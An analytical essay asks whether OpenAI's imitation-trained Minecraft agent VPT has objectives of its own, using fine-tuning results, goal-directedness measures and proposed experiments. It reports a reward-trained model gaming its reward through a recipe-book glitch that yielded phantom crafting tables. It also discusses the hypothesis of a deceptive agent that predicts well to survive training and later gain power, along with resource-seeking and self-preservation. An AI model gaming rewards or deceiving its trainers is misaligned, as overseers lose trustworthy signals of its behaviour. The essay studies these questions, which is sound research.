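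In an internal tournament, human judges preferred GROOT's play to that of the best earlier agent, a version of STEVE-1, about 70% of the time. GROOT's results depend heavily on the reference video. Cai and colleagues trained GROOT from scratch rather than from VPT's weights, so the clusters are evidence that recordings of human play contain separable activities, but not that VPT represents them.

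### Where instruction-following stands in 2026

Newer agents follow instructions far more reliably. *GROW* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares average success rates on more than 800 short Minecraft tasks.

| Agent | Mining and chopping | Crafting and smelting | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT (248 million parameters) | 6.0% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| STEVE-1 | 8.0% | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| GROW | 59.6% | 68.4% | 49.0% |

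GROW starts from a general vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. It learned to imitate contractor recordings that Wu and colleagues had paired with instructions, and then received rewards for completing eight of the tasks. In one test, the instruction was to kill a witch who started out of view. GROW succeeded half the time, while the two agents it was compared with never did. Searching for an off-screen target is better evidence of an aim than attacking a visible one, but here the aim came from the instruction and the rewards.

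For longer tasks, researchers now often keep the aim outside the network that presses the keys. In *HiSTEVE 1.0* (Tang, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a planner chooses one short subtask at a time and a structured memory records what the agent has finished. The system can make an iron pickaxe from scratch. It succeeded more than twice as often as a version with the same controller that moved to the next subtask after a fixed time.

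### Does steerability reveal what free play was for?

The steering experiments show that VPT's pretraining supplied skills that an instruction can trigger. Lifshitz and colleagues trained one version of STEVE-1 from random weights and others from VPT models, including a foundation model, all on the same amount of play. The version from random weights learned to collect dirt but could not find and chop trees, while the versions built on VPT could. Li and colleagues used VPT as the part of their own agent that produces actions. When they replaced it with a small network without VPT's training, the number of logs the agent collected fell from 15.0 to 7.2.

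An instruction may trigger a skill that served no aim before. If the foundation model had only local habits, fine-tuning could link the words "chop wood" to the habit of hitting trunks. The wood count would then rise just as it would if the words had selected an aim of gathering wood. Distinguishing these explanations requires observing what the model does when no tree is nearby.

OpenAI's text-conditioned model shows slight evidence of such searching. It travelled farther when told to collect seeds, and Baker and colleagues suggest that this was because it sometimes had to reach an area with grass. But players also walk around while collecting seeds, so a model that imitates them would travel farther even if it wasn't looking for anything.

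STEVE-1 is a clearer example, but its aim seems to come from the fine-tuning. When Lifshitz and colleagues told a version with less instruction training to look up and punch a tree for wood, it often looked up and punched the air. A version with more of this training first walked over to a nearby tree. Both had the same kind of pretraining, so the extra training seems to have taught the model to connect the walking with the punching.

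The choice of starting weights for STEVE-1 is another reason not to infer VPT's aims in free play from how it behaves after fine-tuning. Of the VPT models that Lifshitz and colleagues tried, the best starting point was one that OpenAI had already trained with rewards. They also remark that the reward-trained models all act quite similarly. If only models whose play mixed many aims became easy to steer after fine-tuning, these narrow models should have been a poor starting point.

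## How does play change after training on narrower data or a reward?

OpenAI also changed how VPT plays without giving it instructions, by training the foundation model further on narrower recordings or with rewards. The resulting models have the same design and see the same kind of screen, so comparing them with the foundation model's free play helps show how play changes when training favours one kind of outcome.

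### Two narrower sets of recordings

Baker and colleagues fine-tuned the foundation model separately on two sets of recordings by behavioral cloning, then ran each new model in fresh survival worlds with no task. The table gives each new model's average amounts as multiples of the foundation model's.

| | Early-game model | House-building model |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | 4.3 | 7 |
| Planks | 6.1 | 59 |
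| Crafting tables | 2.5 | 213 |
| All crafting | 5.5 | 59 |
| New items | None | Wooden tools, cobblestone, stone tools |

The early-game model did more of what the foundation model already did. It made no wooden tools, although its training recordings cover the first five minutes of videos and a proficient player has wooden tools after 1.2 minutes. This may be partly because OpenAI selected the videos loosely. It searched the text accompanying each video for phrases such as "episode 1" and "new world", but also for the word "start", so a description inviting viewers to start a free trial would have matched.

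Dividing the multiples by each other shows that the early-game model made about 1.4 times as many planks per log as the foundation model, but only about 0.4 times as many crafting tables per plank. If the training had strengthened an aim to get tools, a larger share of the planks should have become tables. A stronger habit of turning logs into planks fits these ratios better, though the foundation model makes tables so rarely that a few episodes in which it made many could distort the comparison.

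The house-building model gathered more wood than the foundation model, but the larger change was in how it used the wood. It made about 8.4 times as many planks per log and 3.6 times as many tables per plank.

This took little extra training. The house-building recordings are only 0.6% as long as the web videos, and OpenAI needed about six hours on 16 graphics processors to train on them twice. A network that started from random weights did far worse on the same recordings. Baker and colleagues also fine-tuned foundation models that had learned from less video, and only the one trained on the full 70,000 hours, which was also the largest network in the comparison, went on to make stone tools. The foundation model therefore seems to have had much of what toolmaking requires but made little use of it in free play.

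The two sets of recordings differ in source as well as subject. The house-building set comes from the same game engine as the test and contains real keypresses, while the early-game set consists of web videos with inferred keypresses. The house-building model also raided villages and hunted animals more often than the foundation model, though neither activity is needed to build a basic house of dirt, wood and sand. Better recognition of what is on the screen could increase all of these activities, so the factor of 213 doesn't measure how strongly the model leans towards building houses.

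### Forty crafting tables an hour

Baker and colleagues state the multiples relative to the foundation model without fine-tuning, and their standard test lasts an hour. The baseline for tables should therefore be the 0.19 per hour from free play:

$$213 \times 0.19 \approx 40 \text{ tables per hour}$$

The number of planks makes this plausible. Forty tables take about 160 planks, and the foundation model made a fifty-ninth as many planks, so it must have made at least 2.7 an hour. In Google DeepMind's test, it obtained planks in 30.6% of episodes. If the share was the same in OpenAI's test, it made an average of about nine planks in those episodes, which takes two or three logs.

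Forty tables an hour is one every 90 seconds, more than seven times the contractors' general rate of 5.44. The difference in tasks explains some of this gap. The contractors who recorded house building started each attempt in a new world, had ten minutes, and commonly spent the first two making a wooden pickaxe and then stone tools. One table per attempt would be six an hour at their ordinary pace, or about nine with the pauses cut out. Reaching 40 an hour would take about seven tables per attempt at that pace, or four to five without the pauses. Baker and colleagues don't report how many tables these contractors made.

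The length of the test may matter more. The house-building recordings were capped at 20 minutes, but the model played for 60, so for the last 40 minutes it had no examples from this set of what a player does at that stage. The recordings also contain many moments when a player has wood, sees no crafting table, and is about to make one. If the model walks away from its table and collects more wood, the screen again resembles those moments, and the first table soon drops out of its short memory. A model that faithfully copies the contractors' opening could then repeat it many times. The stone tools in the item bar are a sign that the opening is over, but the model may give them too little weight.

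Making another table can be reasonable, because it takes only four planks and players often find that easier than walking back to the old one. The average could also come from batch crafting, which can turn 64 planks into 16 tables at once. Knowing when the tables were crafted would help show which happened, because a repeated opening would spread them over the hour, while batch crafting would bunch them together.

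None of this looks much like an efficient way to build a house. A builder rarely needs more than one table at a time, and the planks in 40 tables could build two small huts, each five blocks square and three blocks high with a flat roof. The model may also have built walls or houses, but the published rates cover only what it collected and crafted. Finding out whether it was working towards a house would require checking whether it placed blocks next to earlier ones, left room for an interior and came back to unfinished walls.

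### The routine of the diamond-pickaxe model

Reward training produced the diamond-pickaxe model, which plays much more regularly. Its routine is to go to the nearest tree, collect four logs and then make tools. Baker and colleagues compared its success rates with those of contractors who had been trying to get a diamond pickaxe.

| Item | Diamond-pickaxe model | Contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | Over 80% | 57% |
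| Diamond | Almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

The model usually stops after gathering four logs, although the reward function rewards up to eight. Four logs make 16 planks, which is enough for the whole sequence, since a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe and the handles of all four pickaxes take 11. The model is therefore unlikely to be simply seeking logs. Its behaviour fits an aim of getting the diamond pickaxe, but also a routine that training strengthened because it led quickly to larger rewards.

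The success rates don't show whether the model is aiming for the pickaxe or following a routine. Contractors who got a diamond went on to make a diamond pickaxe in about four in five episodes, compared with about one in eight for the model. One might expect such a low rate from a routine with little practice at its last step, more than from a player aiming for the pickaxe. But the pickaxe takes three diamonds, and the model had ten minutes while the contractors' task allowed twenty, so it may have run out of time.

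Cai and colleagues tested GROOT in a tournament that included the foundation, early-game and diamond-pickaxe VPT models. Each agent produced ten clips of 600 frames for each of 30 tasks, and human players judged the clips in pairs. GROOT beat all the VPT versions overall. But the VPT models have no input for a task, so their ratings depend on how well their usual behaviour happens to match the tasks. A model that always heads for trees would do well at "collect wood" and badly at "build a snow golem", whether or not it had an aim.

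### What the contrast says about free play

The diamond-pickaxe model has the same short memory as the foundation model but keeps progressing toward the pickaxe. The foundation model's wandering must therefore have another cause, such as its training or the unfamiliar look of the test game.

The contrast also shows that a strong aim can be easy to see in a model's play. The diamond-pickaxe model gets an iron pickaxe in most ten-minute episodes, while in Google DeepMind's test the foundation model had a crafting table in only 1.7% of hour-long episodes. If the foundation model had a toolmaking objective of similar strength and could recognise the menus, that objective should have shown up in the item counts. Item counts would not reveal an objective such as travelling far or seeing new places, and no one has trained a version of VPT with a travel reward for comparison.

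The diamond-pickaxe model could play as regularly as it does without having a goal. Its training episodes all began in a new world with no items, so a chain of separate responses would be enough. A nearby trunk triggers chopping, logs in the item bar trigger opening the menu, and a finished wooden pickaxe triggers digging for stone. A model that represented the diamond pickaxe and chose its actions to get it would look the same. The two would differ mainly when something breaks the chain, and the few experiments of this kind, such as giving the model logs at the start, have not shown which kind of model it is.

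The way OpenAI got reward training to work fits the idea of a chain. The researchers penalised the model for moving too far from the action probabilities it had before reward training. Without this penalty, the model only learned to collect the four items that the early-game model could already get: logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. Baker and colleagues think that it lost later skills, such as making a wooden pickaxe, before those skills had earned any reward. The reward seems to have strengthened existing pieces of behaviour one after another, rather than first giving the model an aim for which it then found the means.

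Some of the model's actions help only later. In one run, Jucys and colleagues saw the diamond-pickaxe model make a wooden pickaxe, then break its crafting table and pick it up. The reward function counts only one table, so picking it up brings no immediate reward. Having the table helps later, when the model has cobblestone and can make a stone pickaxe without making another table. This is better evidence of an aim than chopping a nearby tree. But reinforcement learning also strengthens actions whose benefits come later, so the model could have learned to pick up the table as one more step in a learned sequence.

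### Phantom crafting

OpenAI also applied reward training to the foundation model without the early-game step. *AI Finds A Way* reports that this model found a glitch in Minecraft's recipe book, a menu that lists what a player can make. If the player clicks on an item there and closes the inventory before the ingredients appear in the crafting grid, the item can show up in the inventory although the player never made it. The player spends no materials on the item and can't use it. The game doesn't record it as crafted, but OpenAI's reward function counted it as obtained. The model collected the reward for a crafting table this way, but had no table on which to make a pickaxe.

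Reward training from the early-game model did not lead to phantom crafting, which the researchers attribute to that model's stronger tendency towards proper gathering and toolmaking. This tendency could matter because a crafting table earns its one point only once. After a phantom table has earned that point, a real one adds reward only through what the model goes on to do with it. A wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe and a furnace are worth up to four more points in total. If the model gets all of these in 1% of the episodes in which it has a real table, the table adds 0.04 points on average, compared with two points if it gets them in half of those episodes. Reward training therefore does little to favour real tables until the model has some skill in using them.

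The explanation is incomplete, because the early-game model made no wooden tools in free play either. Any head start it had must have been small, perhaps just a higher chance of finishing a table the normal way.

The account also conflicts with the original results. According to *AI Finds A Way*, phantom crafting was probably the main reason why training from the foundation model failed to reach even the prerequisites for a pickaxe. But Baker and colleagues report that the model in this run learned everything up to making furnaces and mining iron ore. Mining iron ore takes a stone pickaxe, and making one takes a real crafting table. The run's average reward was also near 13, above the maximum of eight for all the wooden and stone items together. Baker and colleagues say the model got no further because the foundation model was too unlikely to smelt iron, even when it had the materials.

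Jeff Clune is an author of both papers, so the glitch is probably real. The later paper may describe an earlier run, or a phase that ended as training continued. It is less reliable on the details, since it also says that OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach VPT to build a house and run a farm, while the original paper reports such training only for the diamond pickaxe.

If the glitch occurred as described, the reward-trained model learned to do what earned credit for a table, even when that didn't leave it with a usable one. This doesn't show that the foundation model had an objective, because the reward encouraged the behaviour. It does suggest that the foundation model sometimes clicked on a recipe and closed the menu too early, since reinforcement learning can only strengthen actions that a model already takes occasionally.

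Phantom items could therefore also appear in free play, and a test that counts inventory items might mistake them for crafted ones. One released model went straight from the foundation model to reward training. Researchers could check how often it makes phantom tables, then look for the same sequence of clicks in free play.

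## How could one measure whether free play has an objective?

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to work out an agent's objective from its behaviour by searching for a reward function that would explain that behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that a large set of reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. Researchers could therefore certainly find a reward function that fits the foundation model's free play, but finding one would be very little evidence that the play has an objective.

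### Why some reward always fits

The simplest reward function that fits VPT's play gives zero points for everything. All behaviour then earns the same total, so VPT's play and standing still are both optimal. Researchers can't assume that this case never occurs. According to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an agent that wants nothing may behave in any way, including exactly like an agent that wants something.

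Another reward function fits VPT perfectly and has nothing to do with logs or diamonds. Let $\pi(a \mid h)$ be the probability that VPT chooses action *a* after the frames *h*, and let the reward for that action be $\log \pi(a \mid h)$. Many reinforcement learning methods also give an agent a bonus for varied choices, measured by their entropy, *H*. At each step, an agent that chooses with probabilities $\pi'$ then earns on average

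$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi'}\big[\log \pi(a \mid h)\big] + H(\pi') = -D_{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi)$$

This is never above zero, and is zero only if $\pi'$ equals $\pi$, so only an agent that plays exactly like VPT gets the most reward. But the reward amounts to "press the keys VPT would press", which describes the play without explaining it.

Even a sensible reward, such as one point per log, has many equivalents. Researchers can add a term that never changes the best way to play:

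$$r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here *s* is the present state, *s′* is the next one, γ is the discount on future rewards, and Φ is any function of the state. If Φ is 1 in water and 0 on land, the model gains about a point when it enters water and loses about a point when it leaves, so swimming brings no lasting benefit. Adding rewards like this is called shaping. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), shaping is the only ambiguity left in an agent's reward if the agent optimises that reward with an entropy bonus and researchers know its discount and how its world works. Nobody knows whether VPT optimises anything, so this result is of limited help.

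More data from the same world doesn't solve the problem. In a numerical example in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), an algorithm with full information about an agent's policy and world still found a wrong reward function, which led to nearly the same behaviour as the true one.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) says that the common response is to add assumptions until only one reward function remains. Ng and Russell suggest choosing one that rates the observed behaviour much higher than other behaviour. Choosing the simplest one is another option that seems natural, though *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), judging by its title, cautions against relying on simplicity alone.

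A fitted objective should therefore also predict behaviour in new situations. Suppose the model always walks uphill into a forest in one world. It may be seeking wood, shade or height. In a second world, where the forest lies in a valley, a model seeking wood would walk down and a model seeking height would climb. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability* describes how a second experiment can rule out a reward function that fitted the first. The zero reward permits any behaviour, so no such experiment can rule it out, but it also can't predict which way the model will go.

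### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better one can predict a system's behavior by assuming it has a goal than by guessing at random. It is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps them predict what it does.

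To calculate it, researchers first choose a utility function, *U*, which gives a number to each outcome, such as 1 for getting a log and 0 otherwise. They then work out how agents with this goal would behave at every level of skill. For each level, they take the most random behaviour that achieves that much utility, so they assume as little as possible about the agent apart from its goal and its success. The resulting policies have the form

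$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q_\beta(s, d)\big)}{\sum_{d'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q_\beta(s, d')\big)}$$

$Q_\beta(s, d)$ is the value of decision *d* in situation *s*, including its later effects. The number β stands for skill, with zero for random decisions and high values for an agent that nearly always makes the best one. The score of a policy π is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_t \left( \log \pi_\beta(d_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{|D|} \right)$$

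where $|D|$ is the number of possible decisions.

In the researchers' example, a mouse detects cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy gives the mouse's moves an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip. MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two directions, and so does a mouse that always avoids it, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

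MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in a four-by-ten grid world with a cliff and gusts of wind. An optimal agent scored 37.8 when only one square counted as the goal and 18.9 when four did, because more policies do well at an easier goal. Picking up a block of dirt during an hour of Minecraft is likewise so easy that it is hardly evidence of an aim.

If the goal is unknown, researchers can search a class of utility functions for the highest score. With four goal squares, the highest score was 35.4. The agent always went to the nearest part of the goal, so a narrower goal predicted its path better than its actual goal did. But if utility can depend on the agent's own actions, any agent with fixed responses gets the maximum score, for the same reason that "press the keys that VPT would press" fits VPT. If the class leaves out the agent's goal, the score can be misleadingly low. For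 example, a model that sought out new landscapes might score close to zero if utility were based only on a list of items.

### How a copy of purposeful players would score

MEG depends only on behaviour, so a perfect copy of a purposeful player gets the same score as the player. According to *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026), perfect cloning would produce such a copy, at least for almost every situation the players reached. A high score would therefore not show whether the network has a goal or only reproduces the actions of people who had one.

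A model that copies players with different aims can score close to zero, even if every player was purposeful. In the earlier example, gatherers attacked a tree with probability 0.9 and explorers with probability 0.2. If the choice is to attack or pass, and the possible goal is a log, gatherers score 0.37 per tree and explorers score 0.19, because avoiding logs also counts as a goal. Across all its runs, the ideal copy attacks 55% of the trees, and fitting a single utility function to all the runs gives a score of 0.005. If researchers sorted the runs into two groups and fitted a utility function to each, the average score would be about 0.28. To tell an aimless model from one with mixed aims, they would have to test both a single shared goal and several separate goals.

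Habits can also raise the score. A model that holds down the forward key out of habit would score well for the goal of travelling far, because random guessing is a weak baseline. For VPT, predictions based on its habits would be a better one.

An exact calculation for VPT is not yet feasible because it would require the long-term value of every possible decision in an hour of play. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the method may be intractable in complex settings, and they tested it only in small grid worlds. Researchers could make the problem much smaller by scoring occasional choices, such as whether to approach a tree, instead of individual keypresses.

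### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal test. It defines an agent as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt to a wider one, so it isn't an agent. A company that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would charge something else if its customers reacted differently.

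Their main example is also about a mouse and cheese, this time on ice. The mouse ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so the mouse should go right. If the ice changed so that the mouse usually slid the opposite way, it should go left, and a mouse that knew about the change would do so. Kenton and colleagues write the test as

$$P\big(\tilde D \mid \mathrm{do}(\tilde X = x)\big) \neq P\big(\tilde D \mid \mathrm{do}(\tilde X = x')\big)$$

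The system makes its decision by a rule, $\tilde D$, and another rule, $\tilde X$, determines the result. The researchers change $\tilde X$, keep all other rules fixed, and check whether $\tilde D$ changes. They also remove all effects of the decision. If the system had adapted for the sake of those effects, $\tilde D$ should then stop responding to changes in $\tilde X$.

A frozen network such as VPT generally fails this test. OpenAI fixed its weights after training, so the same frames always lead to the same action probabilities, even if the actions' effects change. Kenton and colleagues compare such networks to a thermostat, which would behave the same way if someone connected it to a heater that cools the room. They do count the process of training a network by reinforcement learning as an agent, because retraining in a changed world would produce a different policy.

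The foundation model is trained to imitate videos of players, so changing what an action achieves in the game would change the model only if it changed how people play. If trees stopped giving wood to everyone, players would chop less, and so would a network trained on their new videos. But if trees stopped giving wood only to the network, cloning would produce exactly the same model, because the network never acts in the game during training. The reward training of the diamond-pickaxe model would respond to either change, because it depends on what the network's own actions achieve.

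A weaker version of the test is possible within an episode, since VPT's actions depend on recent frames. Minecraft has a setting that stops broken blocks from dropping items, so the model could chop through a trunk and get nothing. A player who wanted wood would soon try another tree and then perhaps look for a village chest. If the model did the same, this would be good evidence of an aim. If it kept chopping, this would be weaker evidence that it had none, because chopping two logs takes up almost its entire context window, so it may be unable to recognise repeated failure.

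MacDermott and colleagues argue that their measure improves on this approach because it gives a degree of goal-directedness instead of a yes or no, and because researchers can compute it. But they acknowledge that it covers only the situations a system normally encounters, and suggest applying it to deliberately changed worlds in future work.

### A study with the released model

No one seems to have published either kind of test on VPT or a similar cloned agent. The closest work is by Jucys and colleagues, who ran small experiments on the diamond-pickaxe model and ask readers to treat them as anecdotes. They consider such observations uninformative without hundreds or even thousands of episodes. Researchers could run that many with the foundation model, because Baker and colleagues released its weights and the game environment, along with the contractors' recordings.

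Researchers could run the model several times from each of a few hundred starting points and label what it does in each five-second interval. The game can supply most of the labels, since it tracks which blocks break, whether a menu is open, and how far the character moves. The same labels would work for the contractors' recordings.

Directly comparing full hours of play would be misleading, however, because the model's errors may take it into situations that contractors seldom reach. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes this as a limitation of all behavioral cloning. The recordings come with saved games, so researchers could start the model from a contractor's position and compare only the next minute or two.

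The next step is to compare the variation within runs and between runs. The share of the variation that lies between runs is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

In the example with gatherers and explorers, ρ is about 0.49 if each run keeps its aim and zero if the model draws a new aim at every tree. Forests and deserts also make runs differ, so researchers should compare runs from the same start, and only at trees that look similar on the screen. A value near zero would not distinguish a shared objective from local habits, because either would make all runs respond to a tree in the same way.

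Researchers could separate these two by fitting an objective on half of the worlds and using it to predict the model's choices in the other half. They should choose the candidate outcomes, such as wood, food, distance or new places, before looking at the second half. To test for aims that differ between runs, they could fit several objectives, use the first 20 minutes of each new run to infer which one applies, and predict the rest of that run.

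The objective should also add something to a prediction based on habit. For this, researchers could train a separate network on the model's free play to predict its next choice from only the last six seconds of frames. The average gain from adding the objective, over *n* choices in new worlds, is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ \log p(d_i \mid \text{frames}, \text{objective}) - \log p(d_i \mid \text{frames}) \Big]$$

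This comparison can miss an objective that affects how a model responds to the last six seconds. The diamond-pickaxe model reads much of its progress from the screen, so a six-second predictor could learn most of the model's routine, and Δ would be small even if the model had a strong objective. The new worlds should therefore be ones where habit and objective lead to different choices. For example, researchers could fit both predictors on forests and plains, then test them on deserts, islands, and worlds where trees give no wood.

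| Measurement | One consistent objective | Mixture of borrowed aims | Local habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation between runs at similar trees (ρ) | Near zero | High if the aims last | Near zero |
| Δ with one objective for all runs | Positive | Near zero, unless most players share an aim | Near zero |
| Δ with several objectives | No better than with one | Positive, and higher than with one | Near zero |
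| Trees that give no wood | If the objective is wood, the model tries something else | Only runs with a wood-gathering aim try something else | The model keeps chopping |

### How many episodes would be enough?

Suppose researchers want to know whether some change to the starting conditions doubles the foundation model's rate of 0.19 crafting tables an hour. By the usual standards, they need an 80% chance of detecting the doubling and a 5% risk of a false alarm. If tables appear independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. The number of one-hour episodes needed for each condition is then

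$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.19 + 0.38)}{(0.38 - 0.19)^2} \approx 124$$

At normal game speed, one machine could run both conditions in about ten days.

But the two free-play tests together suggest that the tables probably come in clusters of about eleven. The variance would then be about eleven times the mean, and each condition would need about 1,350 episodes. Planks are a more practical outcome to measure, because the model obtained them in 30.6% of episodes. About 38 episodes per condition would be enough to detect a doubling of that share.

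Testing single choices can require even less data. In the earlier example, a copy with borrowed aims attacked a tree with probability 0.77 after attacking the previous one and 0.28 after passing it. Roughly 13 trees of each kind would be enough to detect a difference that large, while detecting a difference between 0.60 and 0.50 would take about 385 of each. Choices within a run influence one another, so these trees should come from separate runs.

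## What does free play show about whether training produces goals by default?

VPT's free play is relevant to a dispute about whether training gives AI systems goals of their own. Some researchers expect that training will usually give a capable system such goals, and that the system will then seek resources and protect itself, because both help with almost any goal. Others think a system trained by imitation only predicts behaviour, so it may act like someone with a goal but has no aims beyond those it copies.

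Much of this dispute concerns large language models, which learn to predict the next piece of text in roughly the way VPT learned to predict the next action. Many of the arguments therefore apply to VPT too.

### The case that imitation yields only a predictor

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, defend the second view. They write mainly about language models before any reinforcement learning. They distinguish the simulator (the network and the software that samples from it) from its simulacra (the characters it portrays). A character can appear to have beliefs and goals if the portrayal is convincing, but in their view the simulator has none.

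Their example is the game of twenty questions. A person answering picks an object and sticks to it, but a language model just gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it sometimes names a different object that fits equally well.

VPT's aims could be like that object. Someone could save the game and the network's memory while the foundation model is chopping a tree, then resume from that save fifty times. If some runs turned to crafting and others to exploring, each might look purposeful, although neither purpose had been fixed when the game was saved.

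### The case that training produces goals

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) also think "predictor" is a good description of language models, but they treat this as a hypothesis that could be wrong. They list nine things a language model might be on the inside, including a loose collection of heuristics, a simulator that picks from a repertoire of people, and a deceptive agent that predicts well only to get through training and gain power later.

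The deceptive agent is on the list because other unrelated goals would get in the way of prediction. An agent that wanted something else would sometimes act on it and predict worse, and training would correct this. VPT shows how the correction works. In the earlier example, players attack a tree with probability 0.55. If a private wish for wood raised the model's probability to 0.65, its average penalty per choice would rise by

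$$0.55\,\ln\frac{0.55}{0.65} + 0.45\,\ln\frac{0.45}{0.35} \approx 0.021$$

The penalty is small, but training consists of reducing it over billions of frames. However, it applies only in situations that the videos cover. Few players spend an hour without tools, so a goal of getting wood that appeared only in that situation would have added almost nothing to the penalty.

Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways training could produce a deceptive agent. In the first, a network learns rough stand-ins for the training goal, then comes to understand the real goal well enough to pursue it for tactical reasons while keeping the stand-ins. In the second, training favours simple networks, and a network with a simple long-term goal can work out what training requires instead of storing a complicated goal. Both depend on the training goal being complicated. Satisfying human preferences is a complicated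 goal, but predicting the next item is a simple one for a network that already has a good model of the world, so Hubinger and colleagues consider the case for deception much weaker for predictors.

VPT is especially unlikely to have a hidden goal that it pursues by predicting well. It sees only Minecraft, so it has hardly any data from which to learn that it is in training, or that good predictions could serve such a goal.

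*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* describes a way that training could produce goals without deception. For example, a language model comes up with a good explanation of a formula, people repeat it in papers and blogs, and the next model trains on those. Training on prediction can then reinforce whatever made the world more like the model's own output. VPT's foundation model had no such feedback loop, because it learned from recordings of people. STEVE-1 had a small one, because VPT models produced some of the play it learned from. The effect could grow if videos of bots playing became common online and people preferred to post certain kinds of bot play.

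### The argument from VPT

An argument against goals by default could run as follows:

1. The foundation model carries out long sequences of human actions.
2. OpenAI trained it only to predict players' actions.
3. Its free play has shown no objective of its own.
4. If training gave systems their own objectives by default, this model would have one, and its play would have shown it.
5. Therefore, training does not give systems their own objectives by default.

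Without premise 4, the others support only a more modest conclusion, that skilled behaviour is not enough to establish an objective.

Premise 1 is less true of longer sequences. The foundation model collects logs in most hour-long episodes but hardly ever makes a crafting table. The things it does reliably take seconds, and a few seconds of practised movement need little guidance from a goal. A model that made diamond tools after being trained only to predict would be a much more interesting case.

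Premise 2 is true of the calculation that adjusted the network's parameters, but the researchers also watched how their models played. Baker and colleagues remark that the loss was not consistently correlated with results in the game, which slowed progress, and they compared some designs by how much the models crafted. If these comparisons guided their choices, the researchers selected slightly for crafting, though a handful of choices could hardly give the network a goal. The larger problem is that knowing how OpenAI trained the network doesn't settle what it does internally.

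Premise 3 is weaker, because nobody seems to have published a test designed to find an objective in the foundation model. The lack of a finding matters only as much as the existing tests were likely to produce one. Suppose an objective is as likely as not to begin with, and the item counts would reveal it with probability *d* and never raise a false alarm. If they reveal nothing, the probability of an objective becomes

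$$\frac{1-d}{2-d}$$

For a strong toolmaking objective, *d* might be 0.95, which would lower the probability from 50% to about 5%. An objective such as seeing new places would barely show up in item counts, so *d* might be 0.1 and the probability would fall only to 47%.

Premise 4 is the hardest to defend. Hubinger and colleagues discard four of their nine candidates, including the loose heuristics and the simulator of people, as inadequate for models that can handle general cognitive tasks at least as well as people. VPT is far below that level, so the discarded candidates are among the most likely descriptions of it. One of their reasons for discarding candidates is that a language model can't simulate only a writer, because what people write depends on their surroundings, so the model has to represent the world as well. That reason doesn't apply to VPT in free play, because VPT only has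 to produce the player's actions while Minecraft supplies the surroundings.

### Is the model too weak to show goals?

A lack of skill can hide an aim. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Minecraft agent called Mirror, which is built from two networks. A video planner generates frames that show what should happen next, and a second network works out which keys and mouse movements would produce those frames. In one experiment, the researchers gave the planner the instruction to chop down a tree and paired it with different versions of the second network. The agent never succeeded with a version trained on random walks, but always succeeded with one that had practised following the planner's videos. The planner and the instruction were the same in both cases, yet someone who watched only the first agent might have concluded that it had no aim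 involving trees.

The reward-trained version shows that VPT's design can support sustained, goal-like play. But that doesn't show that prediction alone would produce a goal in a network of this size. Prediction may produce goals only in much larger networks, and experiments on VPT can't test that.

Weak models are also worth checking for goals because, on the first route to deception, the stand-in goals come early, before the network understands its training well. Hubinger and colleagues likewise find it plausible that an immature language model pursues proxies such as correct grammar. In VPT, comparable proxies might be finishing a swing it has started or moving the cursor smoothly. These would be very hard to distinguish from habits, and they are far from the long-term goals that worry people.

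### Is gathering wood a form of resource-seeking?

Hubinger and colleagues suggest testing language models for signs of agency, including self-preservation and acquiring resources. VPT collects logs, food and village loot, which could look like acquiring resources. Human players collect all of these things too, so predicting what players do is enough to explain the behavior.

For language models, Hubinger and colleagues propose comparing the model's behavior with people's. If the model behaves much more like an agent than humans do, that is some evidence that it isn't just predicting a human, though it could still be predicting an unusually agentic character. VPT's foundation model crafts far less than OpenAI's contractors did and leaves much of its wood unused. In at least half of the episodes in Google DeepMind's test, it collected logs but never had a plank. A player who wanted wood as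 a means to something else would normally use it.

The unused logs don't rule out a simple preference for having logs. To test for this preference, researchers would have to compare the model's log count with that of the players it learned from, but OpenAI has not released those players' videos.

Self-preservation is even harder to assess. Hubinger and colleagues would test for it by asking a language model what it would do if people wanted to shut it down. The foundation model can't answer questions, and nothing on its screen represents the end of a run. Death in the game is the nearest equivalent, but avoiding zombies wouldn't be clear evidence of self-preservation, because a model that only predicts what human players do would also copy players who avoid them.

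### Does a copy inherit the players' goals?

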